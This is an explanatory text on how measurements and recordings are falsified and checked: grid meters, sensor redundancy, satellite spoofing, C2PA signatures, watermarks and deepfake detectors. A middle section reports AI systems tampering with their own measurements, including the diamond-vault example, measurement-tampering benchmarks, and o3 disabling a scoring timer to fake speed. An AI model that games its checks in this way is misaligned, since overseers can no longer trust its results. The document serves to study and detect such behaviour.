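With several unknowns, the attacker may not need to control every meter. Suppose 80 megawatts flow into a junction and divide between two lines, 30 on one and 50 on the other, with a meter on each of the three flows. If he changes only the 30 to 40, the outgoing readings add up to 90 and no longer match the 80 coming in. If he also changes the 80 to 90, the readings balance again. The unaltered meter still shows 50, which is consistent with both the true flows and the false ones.

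An attacker who controls k of the m meters needs a nonzero error c that has no effect on the other m − k. This gives m − k equations in n unknowns, which always have a nonzero solution if there are fewer equations than unknowns. Any k meters are therefore enough if k is at least m − n + 1, which means all three meters for the single quantity and two for the junction. In a large grid he may need far fewer, because many meters depend on only a few of the unknowns, but he may then be unable to choose which error he causes.

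The attacker has to know H, at least for the part of the grid he wants to falsify, and he has to change several readings together, whether at the meters, on the way to the control centre or in its computers. If he can only replace readings, not add to them, he also has to know their current values. A small mistake in his copy of H produces a small extra residual, which may stay below the alarm threshold. Liu, Ning and Reiter used a linear approximation of power flow. Actual flows are not quite linear, so an attack calculated this way would leave some trace in a more exact estimator, and the trace would grow the further he moved the estimate.

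By the same algebra, the company could defend itself if it secured enough meters to determine the whole state by themselves, because any false state would then disagree with at least one of them. This takes at least n meters, and they have to be the right ones, though in the junction any two will do. Independent information that the attacker's calculation leaves out, such as a forecast of demand, can also expose him, but only if the error he introduces is larger than the forecast's own.

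An AI system runs a version of this test when it checks whether its feeds agree. If the drone's coordinates, the hills in its video and the direction of the shadows all match a map of the bridge, that is good evidence against a careless forgery, but much weaker evidence against one made using the same map.

### How many corrupted sensors a system can survive

A system may also need to recover the true value without knowing which of its sensors are under attack. *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2014) shows when this is possible. If every sensor measures the same quantity directly, the system needs at least 2s + 1 sensors to withstand s corrupted ones.

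Suppose there are only 2s sensors, and half read 10 while the other half read 14. The true value could be either, since each explanation requires exactly s corrupted sensors, and the readings can't show which is right. With one more sensor, the s + 1 honest sensors form a majority, and the corrupted ones can't form one even if they all agree.

Real sensors are noisy and their readings rarely match exactly, but the same number of sensors is enough if the system uses the median, the middle reading when all of them are put in order. With 2s + 1 sensors, s + 1 readings are at or below the median and s + 1 are at or above it. The attacker controls at most s sensors, so each group includes at least one genuine reading. The median therefore always equals a genuine reading or lies between two of them. The average lacks this protection, because an attacker can shift it by any amount with a single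 false reading.

Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than correcting it. If at most s sensors are attacked, s + 1 are enough to detect it, because at least one still reads correctly and will disagree with a false value the others share. Two thermometers can show that one of them is wrong, but it takes a third to tell which. Two may be enough for a system with a safe fallback, such as stopping the vehicle or calling an operator.

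Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi also covered systems whose state changes over time according to known rules, and whose sensors each observe only part of it. Such a system can recover its state only if any two different starting states would eventually produce different readings on more than 2s sensors, where s is the number under attack. Adding a sensor whose readings would be the same for both states doesn't help, however reliable it is. Collecting readings for longer helps only up to a point, because no amount of data lets a system recover its state with certainty once an attacker controls half its sensors.

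Engineers cannot confirm the assumed value of s from the readings alone. An attacker who controls a majority of the sensors and makes them agree can choose the median, and the data will look like an honest majority with a few faulty instruments. Engineers therefore have to justify s by asking who can reach the sensors and what the sensors have in common. Three meters that install the same faulty software update count as one, as do three news outlets that rely on the same informant.

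The Paris bets had no margin. On 19 April Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget airport, but Ta Nea reported that critics complained the bets still depended on a single data provider. A rule based on the median of three stations would still work if someone heated one of them. But accurate readings from stations several kilometres apart differ, and a single degree can decide these bets. Three thermometers on one mast would agree much more closely, but a person with a hairdryer who can reach one of them can probably reach them all. Designers of redundant systems often face this choice, because sensors close enough to measure the same thing tend to be exposed to the same interference.

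### Counterfeit satellite signals

In satellite navigation, an attacker can falsify all the redundant measurements at once. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from satellites. It has four unknowns (three coordinates and the error of its own clock), so it needs at least four satellites. With five or more, it can test whether the measurements are consistent with each other, which aviation engineers call receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. This residual test works well against one faulty satellite.

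A jammer drowns out satellite signals, and the receiver usually detects that it has lost its position, whereas a spoofer transmits counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. If the spoofer imitates all the satellites in view and times each signal to match a chosen position, the measurements are consistent and the residuals stay small. The spoofer knows the equivalent of H because the orbits and the format of the open civilian signals are public. Extra receivers on the same aircraft help little because their antennas pick up the same counterfeit signals. Europe's Galileo system now signs its navigation messages, which makes signals harder to forge, but an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay.

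India's civil aviation minister, Ram Mohan Naidu, confirmed a case of satellite signal spoofing at Delhi's main airport in a written reply to parliament in December 2025. Some flights had reported spoofing while using satellite-based procedures to approach runway 10, and their crews switched to contingency procedures. The spoofing did not affect operations at the other runway ends, where conventional navigation aids were available. These aids use fixed radio transmitters on the ground, and forged satellite signals don't change what those transmitters send, so a pilot can use the aids to check the satellite position and to land without it.

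A chart was enough to show that some ships' reported positions were wrong. Large ships broadcast their positions, which normally come from their own satellite receivers. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, many ships near the Strait of Hormuz appeared to be in impossible places. Reuters reported that tracking data had put the oil tanker *Front Eagle* on land in Iran on 15 June. Two days later it collided with another tanker, the *Adalynn*. The false positions may not have caused the collision, which the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates attributed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. A crew can also find its position without satellites, by using radar echoes of the coast or bearings on landmarks.

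Aircraft and many drones also carry inertial sensors, which track movement by measuring acceleration and rotation, without any outside signal. If the satellite position jumps by 50 kilometres in a second while these sensors register steady flight, the jump is false. But inertial estimates drift, so the system has to tolerate some disagreement. If it allows for a drift of one kilometre an hour, a spoofer who moves the false position by half a kilometre an hour will go undetected, and after two hours the drone will be a kilometre off course. The check still limits how fast a spoofer can push the drone off course. It is much less useful if the navigation computer regularly uses the satellite position to correct the inertial one, because the inertial position then picks up the same error.

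If the relief agency's system receives only the final coordinates stamped on the drone's video, it can't run any of these comparisons. It would also need the inertial record, each signal's arrival time, and preferably the height the drone measured by radar. It can still match the hills and the river in the video with a map, because a counterfeit satellite signal doesn't affect the camera.

### When an AI system tampers with its own measurements

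An AI system can also falsify measurements itself, without an outside attacker, if people reward it for what the measurements show. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its owners check on the diamond through a camera. If they train the system to produce reassuring pictures, it may learn to keep the diamond safe or to place a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. Adding more cameras makes the deception harder, but the system could learn to fool all of them.

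*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns this into a test with four collections of text examples. One is a simplified version of the diamond vault, and another consists of computer programs with tests meant to show whether they work. Each example comes with several measurements of whether a desired outcome occurred. In some examples all the measurements are positive because the outcome occurred, and in others because something tampered with the measurements. The task is to tell these two groups apart.

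The measurements alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a full set of positive readings, just as Mrs Stewart's card score fitted both deception and telepathy. The detector therefore needs other information. Roger and colleagues gave it a language model that could accurately predict the measurements from the text, and a set of easier examples that people could label with confidence. They reasoned that a model that predicts the readings well may represent the two causes differently internally, even though it predicts the same readings for both. Their best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four collections, but none reached the highest possible performance.

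These were small, artificial tasks with language models from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about present systems. Later research has had similarly mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) looked for unusual internal activity in models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

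By then, tampering had also appeared in ordinary evaluations without anyone having planted it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a program that ran quickly on a graphics processor. The scoring code was meant to wait for the processor to finish before stopping the clock, but o3 disabled the wait, so the clock stopped before the work was done. The clock kept time correctly, just as the Paris thermometer may have measured its surroundings correctly, but the reading no longer matched the program's speed. METR found that o3 had exploited the scoring or the set-up in about 30% of its attempts at one group of AI research tasks, and in under 1% of attempts at a larger and more varied group.

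METR noticed some of this cheating because the scores were impossibly high, and it could then read the model's code to find out why. An implausible score is a useful warning, like a 5 °C rise on a cooling evening, but it appears only when the cheating exaggerates the result by a lot. A model that made its program look 10% faster would have given METR much less reason to read the code.

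## Signatures and watermarks on recordings

When somebody heats a thermometer or feeds a drone false satellite signals, the recording is wrong from the start, and no check on the file can correct it. Other recordings are accurate when made but are altered before they arrive. If a drone films the bridge at dawn and the clip then passes through four strangers' accounts, the relief agency's system can usually check whether any of them altered it by using a cryptographic signature, as long as the file still carries one when it arrives.

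### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials, the C2PA standard, combine two older tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing one pixel gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same number. To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key that they keep secret. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but can't create a new one.

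A photograph with Content Credentials goes through four steps:

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture.
2. It writes a record, called a manifest, which contains the hash and a list of statements about the picture, such as the time, the camera model and any edits.
3. It signs the record with its private key and attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the matching public key. It can also obtain a timestamp from a separate service, as evidence of when the signature existed.
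4. The recipient runs a checking program, which computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the record, checks the signature, and traces the certificate back to an authority on a list of approved ones.

C2PA's security notes grade the result of checking a file. A file is "well-formed" if software can read it without errors. It is "valid" if the signature also matches and the certificate was in date and has not been revoked. It is "trusted" if the certificate also leads back to an approved authority. If someone later crops a picture with a compatible program, the program writes and signs a new record that refers to the old one. The signer is normally a device or a program. Since version 2.0, the core standard has not covered people or organisations as signers, though a record can include a separate statement of who took the picture.

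A file's signed record is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, some social media sites remove it when people upload a file, and C2PA doesn't prevent anyone from removing it completely. Compressing a picture again also changes its bytes, so the hash no longer matches even if the picture looks the same. A mismatch therefore shows that the file has changed since signing, but either a forger or a messaging app could have changed it.

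### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature means that the protected parts of the file have not changed since someone with a particular private key signed them. It doesn't show that the statements in the record were true when they were signed, or that the scene was what it seemed to be.

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that misleading records are easy to make. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and signed them with two kinds of record. One identified the picture as AI-generated. The other listed only an edit in a photo editor and left out the field for the picture's origin. Both kinds had valid signatures, because C2PA does not require signers to disclose that a picture is AI-generated. The researchers issued their own certificate, so a checker that required an approved authority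 would not have rated the pictures "trusted", the top grade. An approved signer who left out the same field would get that grade.

Suppose that, in the bridge example, fabricated clips are only a fifth as likely as authentic ones to carry a valid signature. A signed clip then raises the probability of a strike to 29%, compared with 23% for an unchecked clip and 31% for one that passes a perfect manipulation check.

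The system learns even less from a missing signature. If 5% of authentic clips and 1% of fabricated ones are signed, an unsigned clip leaves the probability at 23%. The system would learn more if nearly every camera signed its pictures and every platform kept the records, since an unsigned clip would then be unusual.

### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust in their work. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

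He used the multiple-exposure mode, which lays one frame over another. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes how he supplied a file without credentials from a second camera as the first frame, then took the second frame with the lens cap on, so it added only black. The finished picture was in effect the second camera's, but it carried the Z6 III's signature and passed an online check. A few weeks later he did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*.

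The fault was in the camera's software, which signed a composite without checking that all its parts came from a camera with credentials. Horshack did not break any cryptography. The camera signed with its real key, Nikon had issued the certificate, and the hash matched the finished picture, so checking the signature could not have distinguished the pug from a news photograph.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. It then invalidated every certificate it had issued to cameras since the launch and told their owners that the credentials on their pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance. This affected genuine photographs as well as forgeries. C2PA allows an issuer to limit revocation to signatures made after a given time, which helps if someone steals a key on a known date, but the Z6 III had been vulnerable since the first day.

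The pictures still passed after the revocation because checking tools, which Nikon did not control, didn't look up revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced the lookup, his pictures failed. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Under C2PA's notes, revocation is a reason to call a file invalid, but the lookup is optional and can take place when the camera signs, before anyone could have discovered a fault like this one.

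Nikon promised to announce the return of the service on its website. It does not seem to have done so by October 2026.

### The formal analysis of 2026

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the first formal security analysis of the standard, by a team from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency. The team used a mathematical model of the protocol to work out what an attacker could do, and also tested real checking programs, including on the signed AI picture. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate used to sign the picture, which the paper dates to November 2025, Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid. Verifieddit, another program that C2PA had certified, reported it as invalid. Neither program reported the revocation.

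They measured the standard against five goals, and concluded that it met none of them.

| Goal | Who set it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect tampering with the record | C2PA | Checkers may accept certificates whose keys are known to be compromised |
| Detect changes to the protected parts of the file | C2PA | The same |
| Signer and checker agree on the timestamp | The analysts | An attacker can replace the timestamp without detection |
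| Certified checkers agree with each other | The analysts | One calls a file valid and another calls it invalid |
| Detect a change to any part of the file | The analysts | Signers may leave parts of the file unprotected |

C2PA never promised the last three, so failing to provide them is different from failing to provide the first two. The first two failures also require an attacker with a compromised key. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is sound, and they do not claim that an outsider without a key can alter a protected pixel and keep the signature valid. They object that keys leak and cameras have faults, and that a system that can't reliably revoke a bad certificate gives little protection once this happens.

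The timestamp is added after the picture and its record are signed. It protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to it, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. Footage of last month's strike on the bridge could then appear to have been signed this morning. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting evidence of the time inside the signed data, where any change to it would break the signature.

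The unprotected parts matter just as much to a route planner. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone puts a photograph's coordinates in a part of the file that the signature does not cover, because C2PA wanted people to be able to remove private details later. The team changed the coordinates in one photograph, and a certified checker displayed the false location without a warning. A system that found the signature valid and then took the bridge's position from the same file would be relying on data that anyone could have edited.

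Files can also fail signature checks without any tampering. An unaltered image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. An archive that discarded every file that failed would lose authentic records.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They originally examined version 2.2 of the standard, and they report that version 2.3, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggested changes. Version 2.4, from April 2026, includes no more of them. The coalition behind C2PA does not appear to have published a reply.

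### What finding a watermark shows

A signed record is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot does not include it. An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. Software adds the watermark by changing many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching decoder can recognise. The pattern often survives compression, cropping and screenshots.

Nemecek and colleagues used Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides a 256-bit message in a picture. The decoder reads 256 bits from any picture, and if the picture has no watermark, about half of them will match the message by chance. The researchers counted the watermark as present if more than 75% of the bits (192) matched. If the bits from an unmarked picture behave like tosses of a fair coin, the average number of matches is 128, with a standard deviation of 8. The threshold is then eight standard deviations above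 the average, and the probability that an unmarked picture exceeds it is less than one in a hundred trillion.

How far a detected watermark can be trusted depends less on the chance of a coincidental match than on whether the watermark was forged or came from a minor edit. An attacker who learns the algorithm can add a false watermark to an authentic photograph, and a photographer may have used an AI tool that added one while removing a speck of dust.

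Google's watermark, SynthID, helped expose a fabricated picture in December 2025. After two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Australia, a picture spread on X that seemed to show the attack was staged. In it, a make-up artist painted blood on a smiling man who looked like Arsen Ostrovsky, one of the wounded. For Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged*, a reporter uploaded the picture to Google's chatbot Gemini, which had been able to check for SynthID since November, and Gemini found the watermark.

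Chatbots sometimes invent the results of watermark checks, so a separate test is useful. Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* reports that Google's reverse image search, which also looks for the SynthID watermark, labelled the picture "made with Google AI". However, both tests rely on the same watermark, so both would be wrong if somebody had forged it.

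Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot told users or Gizmodo that the picture was real, and three free detectors also classified it as real. ChatGPT cited natural anatomy as one reason, although the make-up artist seemed to have an extra finger. The chatbots' explanations were about how the picture looked, but the watermark gave Gemini evidence that does not depend on how convincing a picture is.

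A SynthID watermark shows that Google's software made or changed the picture. It does not by itself show that the scene never happened, since a lightly edited photograph of a real event could carry the same mark. The case against the Bondi picture was much stronger because the bloodstains did not match those in Ostrovsky's television interview from the scene, the lettering on his shirt was garbled, and cars in the background merged into each other.

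### What a missing watermark shows

If Gemini had found no mark, the picture could still have come from another company's model, or from Google's with the mark removed. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking, and a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks. A forger who runs his own copy of an open model can switch the watermark off, as Nemecek and colleagues did with the built-in watermark in Stable Diffusion XL.

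Finding a Google watermark is much stronger evidence than not finding one. As an invented example, suppose that a picture is as likely to be fabricated as authentic, that 10% of fabricated pictures carry a readable Google watermark, and that one authentic picture in 1,000 carries one because of a small edit or a forgery. Finding the watermark then raises the probability of fabrication from 50% to 99%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 47%.

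The same imbalance caused trouble in July 2026, when a fake photograph showed the American senator Mitch McConnell on life support. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that an invisible watermark revealed the fake. A few days later, his office released an authentic photograph to end the rumours. Some tools found no trace of AI in it and others gave a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could prove that it was genuine. A signature from a well-secured camera would have been better evidence, because it can support a picture's authenticity.

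Watermark detectors also can't refute a false caption on an authentic picture. After the Bondi attack, people shared an authentic picture of a survivor and called him a "crisis actor", someone hired to pretend to be hurt, according to *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Standard.

### Combining the signals

A signed record and a watermark can be used together, but they can contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues watermarked their AI pictures, then signed them with a record that mentioned only a photo editor. The signature was valid and the decoder found the watermark, so each check passed separately. The researchers call this combination an authenticated fake, and they know of no checking service that compares the two results.

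Their remedy is a program that reads both signals and raises an alarm if a valid record doesn't mention AI but the watermark indicates it. It classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. But every file began as an AI-generated picture, so the test measured whether the program could identify the signals in a file, not whether it could tell a photograph from a fake. The researchers also knew which watermark to look for, and nobody was trying to remove it.

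A third method, fingerprinting, leaves no mark in the file. A company computes a "soft" hash of a picture, which changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture, and stores the hash in a database. A later copy can then be traced to the original. However, two different pictures can have the same soft hash, and an attacker can create such a match on purpose.

In their study for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could conclude from all three methods together. They listed 60 combinations of results, such as a missing record with a readable watermark and a matching fingerprint, and analysed them on paper rather than in laboratory trials. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a secure online service had created and signed the media, and databases linked every watermark and fingerprint to a stored copy of the signed record.

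Of the 60 combinations, 20 gave high confidence, all in one of two situations. Either the file still has its signed record and the hash matches, or the record is missing but a watermark leads to a stored copy of it whose hash matches the file. The certainty comes from the exact hash in both situations, and the watermark only helps to find it. If the hash doesn't match, the file has been changed since signing, and a watermark or fingerprint can suggest where it came from but not what has changed.

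The result does not mean that a third of files can be verified with high confidence. Some of the 20 combinations differ only in the result of a check that no longer matters once the hash matches, and the 60 are not equally common. High confidence means only that neither the file nor the record has changed since signing. Young and colleagues could vouch for the record's accuracy only when Microsoft had both generated and signed the media online.

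### Why ordinary cameras fall short

A camera in the field offers less protection than a data centre. The administrators of an online signing service control its machines and have good reason to run it honestly. The owner of a laptop or simple camera also controls the device, but may be the forger. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the private key, but often can't stop them from running a program that uses the key to sign something else. Young and colleagues therefore conclude that conventional offline devices cannot give high-confidence results.

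They recommend secure enclaves, areas of a processor that the owner's other software cannot interfere with. The enclave must also receive the sensor's data by a protected route, or it will sign whatever a forger sends it. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard lets a certificate record how secure the signing device is, so that a checker can give less weight to signatures from a weak device.

Young and colleagues considered the problem fairly manageable on current phones, which can detect some kinds of tampering. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) has since reported getting AI-generated pictures signed as photographs from Google's Pixel camera app, which holds C2PA's highest security rating. If he is right, an AI system should allow for the possibility of forgery even when a certificate shows that rating.

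People often most need trustworthy recordings where there is no internet connection. The drone at the bridge may be in such a place. The relief agency could reduce the risk of interference by using its own drones, guarding them, and uploading each recording as soon as there is a connection.

### Reversal attacks

Some attacks leave the technology working as designed and exploit how people read its results. Young and colleagues call them reversal attacks, because they make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic.

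An attacker who wants to discredit a real photograph of a damaged bridge can use an AI tool to erase a bird from the sky. The tool adds a watermark and signs an accurate record stating that AI changed part of the picture. A verification site that reads only the watermark then labels the picture "AI-generated", and the attacker can claim the damage is fake. Young and colleagues suggest that sites show which area changed and, if possible, a small copy of the original, so that viewers can see that the edit removed only the bird.

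In the opposite attack, the attacker strips the record and watermark from an AI-generated picture, then adds a statement that a camera took it, signed with a stolen certificate. A checker will reject the picture if someone has reported the certificate as stolen and the checker looks for such reports. Until then, the picture will pass even careful checks, as the pug picture did.

A third attack works on pictures without secure records. Ordinary metadata has no signature, so anyone can change the date and make an old explosion look like this morning's. Young and colleagues recommend that public checking sites ignore such metadata and show only high-confidence results, leaving weaker clues to investigators who know how those clues can mislead. Viewers would then see fewer false labels, but they would get no answer for many authentic pictures.

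Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not take part in the study, thought the study's approach would make deception considerably harder if the whole industry adopted it, though skilled attackers could still get through. Microsoft has not committed to following the recommendations across its own products, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. Young and colleagues expect that most files will give a checker no usable record, watermark or fingerprint until C2PA is more widespread. The checker then has to work from the picture itself and whatever it can learn about where the picture came from.

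## Detecting fabricated and altered images

If a picture has no signed record, readable watermark or matching fingerprint, a system can still run a detector on it. The detector examines the pixels and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score should mean that software is more likely to have generated or altered the picture. Tools commonly label a picture fake if it scores above 0.5.

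### How a detector learns

Developers train a detector on many photographs and many generated pictures, each labelled as one or the other. The detector's internal weights are adjusted until its scores fit the labels as well as possible. Developers then test it on labelled pictures that it has not seen. They don't specify what it should look for, so it may use any difference between the two groups that helps it match the labels.

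In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a very simple detector. It uses an encoder, a network that has learned general visual features from unlabelled pictures, to turn each patch of a face into a list of numbers. The detector averages these lists over the whole face, multiplies each number in the average by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is high, it labels the face as fake. Training sets only the weights in this sum and leaves the encoder unchanged.

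Detectors can use several kinds of trace. Many generators compute a picture on a small grid and then enlarge it, which can leave a faint, regular pattern. Face swaps can leave a seam where the new face meets the original skin. Diffusion models generate a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. To detect their output, some detectors pass a picture through such a model's encoder and decoder, which tends to change a generated picture less than a photograph.

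Most of these traces are small, and ordinary processing damages them. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that forgers' finishing steps, such as smoothing edges and re-encoding the file, also hide obvious traces, though they can leave new ones.

Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, measured how image processing affects a detector sold by their own company, BitMind. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic image. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.936 on the original images to 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after shrinking. A program that enhances faces raised it to 0.996, so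 some processing makes fakes easier to detect.

A detector can also rely on incidental differences between the real and generated images in its training set. If all the photographs are JPEG files and the generated pictures are not, it can score well just by recognising JPEG compression. A forger could defeat such a detector by saving the fake as a JPEG. Miyachi and Uys report that later analysis found such differences, in both compression and resolution, in GenImage, a widely used test collection.

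The choice of training pictures can matter more than their number. In *SSAFE* (2026), a detector trained on 50,000 pictures from a collection called OpenFake caught every test picture from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, but accepted only 29.7% of authentic photographs. A detector trained on a curated set of 10,000 pictures caught 94.2% of the GPT-Image-1 pictures and accepted 98.3% of authentic photographs.

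Fakes from unfamiliar generators are harder to detect because they may not contain the traces that the detector has learned. Pagon and colleagues trained a simple video detector on authentic footage and fakes from one generator, Open-Sora. Its AUROC was 1.00 on Open-Sora videos and 0.63 on videos from another generator, Wan. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) examined the same problem over time, using 10,866 AI-generated images that circulated between 2023 and 2025. Detectors caught a smaller share of the newer images while their false positive rates stayed roughly the same, so an ageing detector errs mainly by missing new fakes.

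Small edits are hard to detect because nearly all the pixels are still authentic. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a photograph that somebody submitted as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. An AI edit had removed two parked vehicles and left most of the scene unchanged. Conversely, a phone's AI brightening filter may leave traces of generation across a picture that still shows what happened.

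### Five tools and 15 war photographs

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, tested commercial detectors on both kinds of edit. For *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), its analysts took 15 authentic images of the war between the United States and Iran from credible sources such as Reuters and *The New York Times*. They used ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to make two altered versions of each: a light edit that improved the lighting and blurred the background, and a heavy edit that changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike on a ship. They ran all 45 images through five tools, using the free or cheapest version of each.

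| Tool | Authentic, called fake | Lightly edited, called fake | Heavily edited, called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% | 15 of 15 |
| Sightengine | None | 27% | 5 of 15 |
| Hive | None | 27% | Fewer than 12 |

Ten of the 75 verdicts on authentic images were wrong. Sightengine and Hive made none of these errors, but they also missed more of the heavy edits than the other tools did. One would expect this if the tools had different thresholds for calling an image fake, and the makers' replies support that explanation. ScamAI's co-founder said his tool counts any AI filter as manipulation. Sightengine's founder said its basic model looks for fully generated or heavily edited images, and the company sells other models for lighter edits. A "fake" verdict on a lightly edited picture is correct if the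 user wants to know whether AI was used to alter it, but a false positive if the user wants to know whether the scene is fabricated.

The chief executive of ZeroGPT blamed some false positives on resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur. He added that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. A detector may therefore be least reliable on the pictures that a system monitoring a war needs to check.

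Running more than one tool did not reliably settle whether a picture was real, because at least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 pictures. Someone who wanted to discredit an authentic photograph could also exploit this disagreement by trying all five tools and publishing only a result that called it fake. The ten false positives fell on between six and ten photographs, so this would have worked for 40% to 67% of the authentic photographs in the test.

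### The Netanyahu café video

During the war, a rumour spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He responded by posting a video of himself drinking coffee in a café. Users ran the clip through Hive, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and some presented this score as evidence that he was dead.

Comparison with other pictures and videos of the same café confirmed that the video was authentic, according to Blachez and colleagues. A filter or light edit seems to have slightly blurred the background, which apparently misled the detector. Hive did not reply to NewsGuard's questions.

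The probability that the video was fake depends on how common fakes are among similar videos, not just on its score of 96.9%. Suppose such scores are accurate for a collection in which half the videos are fake. The score then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 31. If only one in 100 videos of this kind is fake, the score raises the probability from 1% to 24%. Even 24% is too high if blurred backgrounds often push authentic videos to the same score, because the likelihood ratio is then closer to 1.

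The score also could not settle the question of Netanyahu's health, because a living politician's office can post a fabricated video too.

### How often a "fake" verdict is right

AI or Not did very well in the NewsGuard audit, with one false positive in 15 and no missed heavy edits, but most of its "fake" verdicts could still be wrong when few pictures are fabricated. Suppose these are its true error rates and 5% of the pictures reaching a system are fabricated. Out of 300 pictures, the tool would catch all 15 fabricated ones and wrongly flag one in 15 of the 285 authentic ones, or 19. Only 15 of its 34 "fake" verdicts, about 44%, would be right.

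If half the pictures were fabricated, 94% of the same tool's "fake" verdicts would be right. A newsroom checking suspicious posts from a war may see a share of fakes close to that, but a relief agency checking its own drone footage does not.

Passing Sightengine's check is weak evidence that a picture is authentic. Sightengine caught a third of the heavy edits. At that rate, if 15 of 300 pictures were fabricated, it would catch five and pass the other ten, along with all 285 authentic ones. A pass would lower the probability of fabrication only from 5% to 3.4%.

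The audit is also too small to establish any of these rates. A tool that wrongly flags 18% of authentic pictures still has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 15 of them (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05), so zero errors in 15 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 18% at the 95% confidence level. If Sightengine's real rate were that high, only about 9% of its "fake" verdicts would be right in the example where 5% of pictures are fake.

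A system's operators can test the detector on authentic footage from their own drones, compressed as it normally is, which is better than relying on published figures. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1%, they need 299 independent authentic clips with no false alarms. They would also need examples of the fakes they expect, which are harder to collect, and a new generator could make them outdated.

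### Accuracy outside the laboratory

Detectors often do much worse on pictures that have circulated online than on the collections researchers normally use. Yu and colleagues searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media for AI-generated or edited images that had circulated publicly, and people checked the evidence for each one. The resulting dataset contains 600 such images and 638 authentic photographs of similar subjects.

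Ten specialised visual detectors all did worse on a new test collection than their averages on eight older ones. The share of fakes they caught fell by 21 to 70 percentage points. One detector's accuracy, weighting real and fake pictures equally, fell from an average of 95% on the older collections to 61% on the new one. It rarely flagged an authentic photograph in the new collection but caught only 23% of the fakes. The best of the ten reached 67% on the same measure, compared with 50% for guessing.

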